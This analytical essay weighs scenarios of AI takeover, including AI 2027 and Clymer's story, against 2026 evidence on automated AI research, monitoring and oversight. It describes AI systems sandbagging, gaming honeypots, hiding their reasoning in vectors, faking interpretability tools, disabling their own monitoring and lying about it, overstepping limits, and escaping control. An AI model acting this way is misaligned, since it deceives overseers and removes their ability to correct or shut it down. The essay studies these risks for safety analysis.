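Outsiders can't check this part of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to say where they depended on the missing material. But it wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. The 80 per cent figure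 is therefore an informed judgement by people who saw the data.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic held a similar view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just under 2, thought this more likely to be too high than too low, and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from other figures in the private version.

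A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company would cross it if overall progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI was plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

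### Is the acceleration real?

The simplest objection is that one exceptional model might have produced the steeper line. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more powerful class of model than its earlier Opus models, and scores jumped. If the jump was a one-off, perhaps from training a larger model, progress might then have returned to its old rate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this account. The unreleased models in METR's data don't, because they keep improving faster after Mythos. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways to see how much depended on presentation, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. So the objection may lower METR's figure somewhat, but a good deal of acceleration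 remains.

A change in training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI looked at four measures of progress across the industry since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speedup in three. The data fit best with separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for older kinds of model. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. People largely developed the training method behind reasoning models, so a doubling in the rate of progress isn't by itself a sign of automated research.

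The test scores are also limited because they come mostly from tasks with clear answers. Those tasks are the easiest for AI to learn, and much of a researcher's work isn't like them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's later survey of public models, also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

Finally, Anthropic is only one company, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers could mean that others have automated less of their research. It could also mean that part of Anthropic's improvement was catching up with or overtaking its competitors, which can happen without the whole field speeding up.

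### Five months ahead, or about on time?

Five days after METR published its result, the AI Futures Project compared it with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

The 1.7 is easy to reproduce. A speed of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80 per cent of 0.9 is 0.72, so the part due to AI brings the speed to 1.72. But 1.72 is the speed of overall progress, and the story's multiplier covers only algorithms, which normally supply about half of that progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, then

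overall speed = ½ + ½ × multiplier

and therefore

multiplier = 2 × overall speed − 1 = 2 × 1.72 − 1 ≈ 2.4

If OpenBrain's multiplier rises smoothly from 1.5 to 3 during 2026, it passes 2.4 in about September. METR's data end in October, so on this conversion Anthropic was a month or two behind the story rather than five months ahead. Anthropic was somewhat ahead of the gradual version in *Situational Awareness*, which has a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027.

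The table repeats the calculation for METR's other figures, assuming in each case that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration.

| Overall speed | Part due to AI | Multiplier for algorithms | When the story reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3, low end of METR's range | 1.24 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 1.4, all developers | 1.32 | 1.6 | Spring 2026 |
| 1.9, central figure | 1.72 | 2.4 | September 2026 |
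| 3, high end of METR's range | 2.6 | 4.2 | March 2027 |

A five-month lead would put Anthropic in the story's April 2027, when OpenBrain's multiplier is already about 5. Overall progress would then be about 3 times normal by the same formula, well above 1.7 times.

Part of the gap probably comes from the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's present speed with its past speed, whereas the multiplier in the story compares a lab's speed with AI help to the speed it would have at the same moment without it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the two can differ because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. If Anthropic's staff lost their AIs tomorrow, they would probably progress more slowly than they did in 2024, which would make the true multiplier higher than 2.4. But for this to account for the whole five months, the staff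 without AI would have to improve algorithms at less than half their old rate, which seems like a large drop after about a year of faster progress.

A different assumption about algorithms would widen the gap. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes a 2.5- to 3-fold speedup in algorithms. The lower end implies that algorithms account for two-thirds of normal progress. METR's central figure then gives a multiplier of about 2.1, which the story reaches in the summer of 2026. "Roughly on schedule" is therefore a safer description than "five months ahead". Either would be a large change from February, when the authors thought the research speedup was well behind schedule.

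Cotra also estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. She assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that with a fixed supply of chips, research output grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speedup in algorithmic progress then requires four to nine times as much labour. After adjusting for the easy improvements having already been made, she estimated a speedup of about 10 times, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but staff reports have been too high before, and a different assumption about how much experiments matter would change her estimate considerably.

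### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

The assessment greatly changed the forecasts. In August, the chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 had been below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the team's model. Now Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave chances of 35 to 65 per cent that AI better than top experts at virtually every mental task would follow before 2028. They called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

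They tried several ways of extrapolating to the superhuman AI researcher:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gave late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of their own speedup gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the team's model that matched a speedup of 1.7 in November gave February 2027. Requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May as well gave a later date.

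These dates are close together, but they aren't independent. All of them use recent data from Anthropic, and two use METR's estimate directly or a similar rate of progress. The February date is the least secure because it comes from the small part of the model's range that fit a result that was very unlikely under the model, and such a poor fit may mean that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues discussed this possibility but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. In August, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was January 2030. Less than three months later, he expected a more difficult milestone in 2027, and he and his co-authors named METR's report as the largest single reason.

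In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought took the assessment as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A self-sustaining explosion needs better models to supply more research labour, more labour to produce more research, and more research to produce better models. Davidson thought the first link was much stronger than he had believed, and the other two only a little stronger.

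On the second link, he argued that if extra labour can double progress, the most pessimistic views about computing power are wrong. In Whitfill and Wu's example where labour substitutes poorly for chips, research effort had a ceiling of 2, which a multiplier of 2.4 would already exceed. But a chip shortage could still hold back progress at a higher multiplier. Some algorithms might also work only in larger training runs, which AI labour can't replace.

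Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that the assessment concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on what comes afterwards. People who expect slow progress often argue that an AI could be superhuman at AI research and still lack data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR's evidence should not change their minds.

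Tadepalli also questions the cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, but labs also use computing power for experiments, and he thinks growth in that is a likely driver. If he is right, the share due to AI is lower than 80 per cent. If it were 40 per cent, the same calculation would give a multiplier of about 1.7, which OpenBrain reaches in spring 2026. Davidson's argument about computing power would also weaken, because extra chips would have caused some of the progress that he attributes to extra labour.

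## Why do the people in the lab not see what the systems want?

Faster research leads to a takeover in these scenarios because the lab's staff don't find out in time that their systems are misaligned. The scenarios give four causes for this, in different mixtures:

- Training rewards what looks good to the grader, so an honest system and a deceptive one can behave alike wherever the grader looks. Cotra's argument about Alex rests mainly on this, and *AI 2027* and Situational Awareness also rely on it.
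- The systems stop reasoning in words that people can read. OpenBrain's models do so in March 2027, and nobody can understand U3's thoughts in Clymer's story. Aschenbrenner expects the same by the end of an intelligence explosion.
- Weaker AIs have to check stronger ones, because people can't keep up with the work. This matters most in *AI 2027*, where Agent-2 checks Agent-3 and Agent-3 checks Agent-4. Aschenbrenner recommends it too, with reservations.
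- Warning signs appear, but they are ambiguous, and people who fear losing a race explain them away. OpenBrain's leaders do this, and so do U3's creators.

A lab might cope with any one of these causes alone. If training hid a system's real goals, its written thoughts could still reveal them, and if nobody could read its thoughts, an equally capable and trustworthy AI could still check its work. The scenarios therefore depend on several of the causes at once, so evidence against one of them weakens the whole account more than it might seem to.

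The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* names similar obstacles, including inaccurate evaluation, AIs that work against the tests, and how hard it is to see what they are thinking. It also emphasises that a lab could learn a lot by studying AI behaviour systematically, especially if it has plenty of AI labour to run the experiments. OpenBrain does a good deal of this research.

### How OpenBrain tests Agent-3

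OpenBrain's plan is to align Agent-3 with existing methods, check that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to help align its successor. The check fails because Agent-3's behaviour is consistent with three possibilities. It may have absorbed the Spec, it may act differently once its circumstances change, or it may be plotting and waiting. Most people in the silo assume that it has absorbed the Spec and expect the doubters to prove otherwise.

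The staff test Agent-3 by having it judge the same plan twice, with its memory wiped in between, to see whether its opinion changes when the plan is presented as a competitor's work instead of OpenBrain's. They also set up "honeypots", which are fake opportunities to misbehave. In one, they tell Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave. The staff have removed specific mentions of honeypots from the training data, but the AIs are now clever enough to guess that such tests exist.

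Agent-3 passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks. On politics, it repeats the typical view of news organisations and educated people, but if it knows the user disagrees, it agrees with the user instead. When staff ask about the AI race, it acknowledges some theoretical concerns and says current methods seem to be working well.

Agent-3's good results on honesty tests in machine learning are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers can test its honesty in machine learning because they can tell which answers are true, and for the same reason they could train it to be honest there. The tests therefore work best on the questions where training has already corrected its behaviour.

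Opaque reasoning makes this worse. An ordinary language model writes its reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In producing one token, it can do only as many steps in sequence as its network has layers, so it has to write down any longer line of thought and read it back. A token carries very little information. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one carries

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

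which is roughly the size of one number inside the network. Agent-3 instead passes whole vectors, each containing thousands of numbers, back to its early layers. *AI 2027* estimates that this could carry over 1,000 times as much information. Its long-term memory also consists of vectors. To find out what Agent-3 is thinking, people have to ask it for a translation or puzzle over the vectors with the few tools they have.

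The same change weakens the AI supervisors. Agent-4's vectors are as alien to Agent-3 as Agent-3's are to people, and Agent-4 is very good at making itself look good to Agent-3. The honeypots don't help much either, because they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well during them.

When the scenario came out, its authors believed that no leading company had adopted this kind of reasoning, and guessed that this was because it made training less efficient. A model can learn to predict every word of a known sentence in parallel, but with vectors it has to work through the sentence one step at a time. They expected better techniques to make the change worthwhile by April 2027. They also described two other changes that could keep people from seeing a model's reasoning. Models might come to think in an efficient artificial language, or companies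 might train the written reasoning to look nice, so that a monitor no longer finds anything bad in it.

### The case against Agent-4

The memo that worried OpenBrain researchers circulate in September 2027 draws on three kinds of evidence.

The strangest evidence is Agent-3's finding that some copies of Agent-4 do better on certain alignment tasks when random noise is added to them. Noise normally makes a network perform worse. One explanation is that Agent-4 was using some of its ability to deliberately underperform, and the noise interfered with that. The improvement could also be an accident, since small changes to a prompt sometimes improve a model's results for no reason anyone can find.

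The probes, simple detectors that OpenBrain has trained on examples of bad behaviour, also raise alarms. They suggest that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover. But Agent-4 has to think about both for its alignment research. Alarms that come while it is doing something else are more worrying, but even these could be false. If a probe wrongly went off on one task in a thousand, and each of the 300,000 copies did one task, the staff would get 300 false alarms.

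The remaining evidence comes from "model organisms", which are models the safety team deliberately made misaligned and then tried to correct with the company's usual methods. The worst of them pretend to be aligned during training and testing and behave very differently afterwards. This shows that hidden goals could survive OpenBrain's training unnoticed, but not that Agent-4 has any.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the three fit together. Suppose the staff start by giving a 10 per cent chance that Agent-4 is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the noise result is three times as likely with a scheming model as with an innocent one, and the pattern of alarms twice as likely. Then

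odds = 1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3

which is a probability of 40 per cent. But Agent-4 has also passed its safety tests. If the staff believed that a scheming model would pass only a quarter as often as an innocent one, they would divide the odds by four, and the probability would fall to about 14 per cent. The model organisms are the reason not to do this. They suggest that a schemer would pass about as often as an innocent model, so the passes are hardly evidence of anything, and the estimate stays near 40 per cent.

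The calculation overstates the chance of scheming if the signs aren't independent. Something peculiar about alignment tasks might make Agent-4 both respond strangely to noise and set off the probes, without any scheming. Still, the memo makes a reasonable case for no longer using Agent-4. A 40 per cent chance of scheming would be far from proof, but it would be enough reason to stop.

The less worried staff reply that both the probes and the tests produce false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm because Agent-3 monitors it and it runs in secure datacentres. They have a fair point about false alarms, but their argument about harm is much weaker, since Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and is a good deal smarter than Agent-3. Agent-4 also has no need to break out, because OpenBrain has given it the job of building Agent-5.

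In the slowdown ending, the staff eventually prove their case. They cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, which forces the copies to write to one another in English. They isolate saved versions of the model from different weeks and ask each about its earlier research. The versions all say that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict one another under detailed questioning. The team also trains a new lie detector on lies found in Agent-4's messages. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier lie detectors because they gave so many false alarms. The team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how networks like itself function, and has hidden this so that it can align its successor to itself.

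*AI 2027* notes that this was enough evidence for OpenBrain's leaders and would have been "far more than enough" for most people. But the team gets it only after the committee has voted to slow down. Leaders who insist on strong evidence before slowing down may never see it, because producing it takes time and cooperation that a company doesn't give while it is racing.

AI 2027 says it is very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming at all. Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at AI research, and it is unclear how hard a real company would look or how many experts it would have looking. The scenario also suggests that an AI might need very little lying or sabotage to align its successor to itself, which would leave less for anyone to find.

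### U3's critics and Aschenbrenner's hopes

Clymer's story depends less on whether people can detect what the system wants, because people at the company already worry about U3 and fail to stop it. U3 later sabotages the safety measures as well. A clear result might have stopped OpenBrain's leaders, who at least want to know what the evidence shows, but it is less obvious that any result would have stopped the company that built U3. This is fair as a worst case, but the outcome depends mostly on the company's behaviour, so readers can learn less from it about which tests would have helped.

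Aschenbrenner takes all four causes seriously but is still fairly hopeful about the first systems somewhat smarter than people. This is partly because neural networks often learn what their developers meant, even from imperfect training. For example, models trained to behave well on English examples tend to behave well in French too. He also argues that a model breaking the law presumably knows it is doing that, and developers may only have to find a way to get at this knowledge instead of teaching the model what lawbreaking is.

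His proposed lie detector rests on the same idea, but he admits that researchers might find several patterns inside a network that look like a signal for truth. One might track what the model believes, and another what a human grader would believe. The two patterns match on every question the researchers can answer themselves, so it is hard to tell which one they have found.

He also admitted that weaker supervisors such as GPT-2 or even GPT-3 couldn't reliably have caught a malicious GPT-4. He thought some simple measures might keep a model's written reasoning readable and true to its real thinking for a while. He advised labs not to train models against their own monitoring tools, since a model might learn to evade them.

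Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* disagree partly about timing. Aschenbrenner hopes that models will still reason in readable English when they become good enough to do alignment research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models stop doing so before that point, so nobody can read the reasoning of the first AI that could solve alignment.

### Models still thought in words in early 2026

The best evidence on this comes from METR, which got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, covering February and March 2026. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so people could probably monitor them by reading it. METR also obtained information about how the companies had built the models, and concluded that none of the models could reason at length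 without writing the reasoning down. This is better evidence than a sample of readable transcripts, because it concerns what the models are able to do.

A model could still write one thing and think another. METR tested this by giving models clues and checking whether their written reasoning showed that they had used them. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had done so, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Models may leave simple thoughts unwritten, but a complicated plan seems much harder to carry out without leaving a trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, calls the ability to monitor this reasoning a unique opportunity for safety.

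Parts of the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 were very odd, filled with words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade", and with references to "watchers". *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that training had pushed the model to make its thoughts unreadable to the people watching. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, says the words are probably more like a person's shorthand notes. They became much more common as OpenAI trained the model to be more capable, and increased faster on ordinary science questions than on alignment tasks, which one would not expect if the model used them to hide misbehaviour.

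A reply to the post about OpenAI points out that strange text isn't necessarily hard to monitor. In one comparison, monitors could learn more from o3's reasoning than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which is much easier to read. But the odd vocabulary still makes important evidence easier to dispute. Schoen says that the words change meaning with context and never acquire fixed definitions. If a transcript seems to show a model misbehaving on purpose, a sceptic can reply that the model was only confused, much as OpenBrain's executives dismiss the alarms about Agent-4.

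Companies can also damage this safeguard by accident. The four companies told METR that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. In August 2026, however, Anthropic published a list of failures in its own safety processes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that one of them was exposing models' reasoning to quite a lot of grading. Grading can teach a model to write thoughts that the grader likes. This is close to one of the alternatives in *AI 2027*, in which the text is still in English but no longer informative.

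This evidence is consistent with the story's schedule, in which OpenBrain adopts opaque reasoning in March 2027, a year after the period METR studied, and its earlier models also think in English. The evidence does show that the change had not come early. A company might also have reasons to resist opaque reasoning. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the company Elaris Labs tries it and finds that it makes cheating harder to catch. Elaris values its reputation for reliability, so it looks for more efficient reasoning that people can still monitor. Its two main competitors adopt opaque reasoning.

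### Pleasing the grader

There is now stronger evidence that training teaches models to please their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in July 2026, studies whether a model aims at whatever it thinks the grader rewards. This is hard to determine because the same behavior usually satisfies both graders and users. If researchers convince a model that its grader rewards a particular style of code, and the model starts to use that style, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users like the style.

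The researchers dealt with this by training a model on made-up documents until it believed that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and then checking which it followed. They tested versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader more often.

This supports an important step in all the scenarios, since it suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can move a model away from what people want and towards what gets a good grade. But the training run left out the safety training that companies normally add, and the study doesn't show that o3 had any plan beyond the next grade. The result fits reward itself, one of the six possible goals Kokotajlo listed for Agent-3, better than it fits the desire for knowledge and power that Agent-4 has in the story. A model that only wants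 good grades could still deceive people but would have less reason to spend months preparing a successor.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* describes a less ambitious kind of deceit. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Some of these actions were egregious. In some long tasks that seemed to have gone well, the agent had cheated. Agent-3 behaves much like this in its first months, when it covers up failures and makes weak results look exciting.

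Other work gives some reason to hope that better training can help. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a separate test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Aschenbrenner was counting on this kind of generalisation.

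In the same experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its score improved, but it did no better in separate audits, so a lab that looked only at the score would have thought the problem solved. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was also less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published in December, where he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts. A company can't yet assume that good training has carried over to situations very different from the training, even though it can.

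### Tests that models recognise

Agent-4 behaves well in honeypots because it can tell that they are tests. Real models had begun to do something similar by 2025. Anthropic reported that in one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said about 13 per cent of the time that it might be in a test. It may have suspected this more often, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would presumably give a lower figure.

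Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that went with noticing a test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on suspecting a test, as Agent-4's did, but the researchers could detect this and partly correct for it, which OpenBrain's staff did not manage with Agent-4. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses Anthropic's work in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an influence on his team's decision to focus on practical problems.

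Outside reviewers have raised the same concern about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its sabotage risk report on the model, Anthropic argued that its current training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. According to METR (2026), Anthropic also said that its tests, internal investigations and monitoring had found no evidence of such goals. In its March review (METR, 2026), METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive this assessment was. Finding nothing is only weak evidence if the search would often miss a dangerous goal. In the story, OpenBrain's model organisms support the same argument.

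Apparently because of this problem, METR put little weight in its *Frontier Risk Report* on artificial demonstrations of misalignment or standard tests of whether models tend to misbehave. It relied more on incidents from real use and on what the companies' training rewarded. The Apollo and OpenAI method is another partial answer. It changes a model's beliefs through training, long before the test, so the test doesn't have to contain an obvious temptation.

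### How far monitors can be trusted

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found that companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. To test this, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort.

This is weaker support for the scenarios than it sounds, because nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, whereas monitors do cover a model's written reasoning. If they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming too, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The monitors may therefore be good enough while models think in words, but much less so if models stop doing that.

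Monitors that look inside the network could help fill that gap, and companies have made real progress with them. Lindsey reported in the December 2026 update that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was turning out to be tractable. These translations were becoming the basis for monitors that Anthropic already used on its working systems. But he wrote that the tools weren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

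OpenBrain is in a similar position. Its attempts to understand Agent-4 in detail fail, but cruder probes do detect something. Aschenbrenner expected much the same in 2024, when he called fully reverse-engineering networks a moonshot and put more hope in lie detectors. Anthropic's monitors, however, add to other checks that still work. OpenBrain can no longer read its models' reasoning, so it has to decide what to do about Agent-4 based largely on its probes.

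Mistakes by the staff can also leave gaps that no monitor covers. Among the failures in Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. The scenarios include little of this ordinary carelessness. Their labs lose track of the systems mainly because the systems are too clever, but a setup mistake can have the same effect in a real lab.

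### What companies did with the warnings

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, 2026). In one June case, an agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare data, but the government didn't hear of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

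Four days after the count reached 19, OpenAI described two more recent cases that come closer to the scenarios. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

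OpenBrain's researchers face a similar puzzle. From outside, an agent that weakens its monitoring because it gets in the way looks much like one that does so to avoid supervision. The false denial makes the innocent explanation a little harder to believe, but models also lie to cover up ordinary failures. Without other evidence, over-persistence is probably the better guess, because METR had found many cases of agents cutting corners to complete a task.

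The cases are also evidence against part of the picture. OpenBrain's staff have to leak their memo, whereas OpenAI found the misbehaviour and told the public about it. Companies also let METR examine their unreleased models. Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" instead of explaining the warnings away. Anthropic thought the evidence might still justify the lower rating, but it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But a company can publish its incidents and carry on at the same speed, and the Medicare case suggests that the people affected may wait months to hear. A list of 19 cases also doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out how many tasks went normally and how many incidents nobody noticed.

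METR tried to estimate how bad an unnoticed incident could be. It judged that, during the period it studied, agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

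METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It also found that the agents of early 2026 were noticeably worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering, and they still did their hard thinking in writing. If many of them had been pursuing long-term plans of their own, some would probably have given themselves away, so the absence of known cases is decent evidence about those models. It will count for less as later models improve at the skills that scheming requires, and it would mean little for a system like Agent-4, since a capable schemer would hide its actions.

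## When does human oversight stop working?

In these scenarios people lose control of an automated lab gradually. Four separate changes are easy to merge:

- People can no longer follow the research.
- They can no longer check it except by asking other AI systems.
- They depend on the system too much to switch it off, or it has spread to places where they can't.
- They formally give it authority to make decisions.

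Each change makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A company whose staff have stopped reading the code can still turn off its computers, and a government can keep the formal right to make decisions for years after it stops making them. Oversight can begin to lapse with the first of these changes, but the loss becomes permanent only when people can't switch the systems off.

In his newsletter *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes a workshop on automated AI research whose participants expected automation to reinforce itself. As people had less to contribute, the lab would give still more of the work to AI, and people would oversee even less of it.

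### OpenBrain from June 2027 to mid-2028

In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer follow the work well enough to contribute in June 2027. Some don't realise this and slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them. The best researchers still give high-level feedback, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up. They take shifts around the clock, and each morning they find another week's worth of progress. By September, people can barely follow the work at all, and their relationship to the AIs is like that of OpenBrain's board of directors to the company.

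AI takes over the checking during roughly the same months. Agent-2 already helps people check Agent-3 in April, and by September copies of Agent-3 review every line of code that Agent-4 writes. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, with copies that watch the network for suspicious traffic, attack it to find weak points, and fix them. OpenBrain has good reasons to give Agent-4 this job, since it is the company's best hacker and China has already stolen one model. But OpenBrain would then be relying on Agent-4 to detect any attack by Agent-4 itself.

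Even monitoring by other AIs is limited. *AI 2027* supposes in a footnote that the company uses 1 per cent of its computing power for monitoring, and that the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4. The monitor could then cover about a tenth of Agent-4's processing. So Agent-3 can read all of the finished code, but most of the thinking behind it goes unmonitored.

People can still switch Agent-4 off. In August, the government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for any datacentre where someone detects suspicious activity. When the Oversight Committee has to decide in October, the main obstacles to shutting it down are therefore the project's dependence on Agent-4 and the fear of China.

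In *AI 2027*, if the committee votes to continue, it soon loses the ability to reverse that decision. Agent-5 arrives in November, having designed much of the monitoring system meant to watch it. It builds a fake interpretability tool that gives correct results in every test but always reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. People can still read all the code, but they can't understand it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4 and nobody wants to pay more for a less capable AI. Humans could probably still shut the AI down in December, which the scenario describes as probably the last month when they had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

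Authority passes to Agent-5 in stages. In November OpenBrain gives it more autonomy in several areas, including product development, lobbying and military research. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of the company's computing power. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Military commanders overcome their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. In 2029 politicians still perform the duties of leadership, but only as a formality.

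Formal oversight grows while people lose real control. The government gets a seat in OpenBrain's management only in October, a month after Agent-4 starts running the company's security. An outsider looking only at who signs decisions would conclude that people had more control at the end of 2027 than at the beginning.

### The same changes in the other works

The lab in Mukobi's story loses control in a few months. By August 2024 Google DeepMind is making progress twice as fast as before, and by December dozens or maybe hundreds of times as fast. The staff presumably lose track between those dates, but the story has no scene of this. They can no longer switch off the model, ALICE, once it escapes just before 26 December. Browning, who briefs the government, doesn't know how many computers it is running on, because nobody has a working way to track the use of computing power. Some of the story's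 readers asked why nobody cut the electricity. One reader answered that quick, decisive action could have worked, but that people gave ALICE too much time.

Ngo gives no dates, but his scenario shows most clearly how relying on AI to check AI could fail. A lab trains an AGI that beats the best humans at almost every computer task, and its researchers immediately start using it to write code. The AGI adds tens of thousands of lines a day, so people would struggle to find a subtle flaw it had planted. The lab could ask other AIs to review the code, but an input designed to make one model misbehave can also work on unrelated models, so the reviewers might fail in the same way as the AGI. They might also collude with it. The turning point comes if the AGI gains privileged access to the lab's servers, because it could then corrupt the training data of the next AGI, copy itself to another country,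 or alter the models that customers use.

In Clymer's story, U3 controls the company's infrastructure and also spreads to rival countries and independent networks, so shutting down one company would no longer stop it. It takes power without people's consent by using fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers and then releasing biological weapons.

Situational Awareness is harder to classify because Aschenbrenner doesn't predict a takeover, and his plan includes relying on AI to check other AI.

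| Work | People can't follow the research | People can check it only through AI | People can't or won't switch it off | People hand over authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | June 2027 for most staff | Partly from April 2027, almost wholly by September | They choose not to in October 2027, and probably can't after December | Gradually from November 2027; near-total deference by mid-2028 |
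| Clymer | As U3 automates research, after early 2025 | No clear date | When U3 controls the company's infrastructure and spreads | Never; U3 takes power by force |
| Mukobi | Probably between August and December 2024 | No clear date | Just before 26 December 2024, when the AI escapes | Never; the AI makes demands |
| Ngo | Soon after the lab starts using its AGI; no date | At about the same time | When the AGI gains privileged access to the servers | No formal handover |
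| Situational Awareness | During an intelligence explosion, about 2028 to 2030 | During the same period, as part of the plan | No prediction | No prediction |

Several of these entries are inferences from the order of events. Only *AI 2027* gives enough dates to show when each of the four changes happens.

### Which change decides the outcome?

In every story that ends in a takeover, human oversight stops working for good when people can no longer shut the AI down. The two endings of *AI 2027* are the best evidence for this. Both start from October 2027, when people can barely follow the research and rely on Agent-3 to check it. In one ending they recover, because they can still isolate Agent-4 and go back to an older model. Losing track of the research is therefore dangerous, but people can recover from it. Formal authority matters even less, since people keep most of it until long after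 they have lost control.

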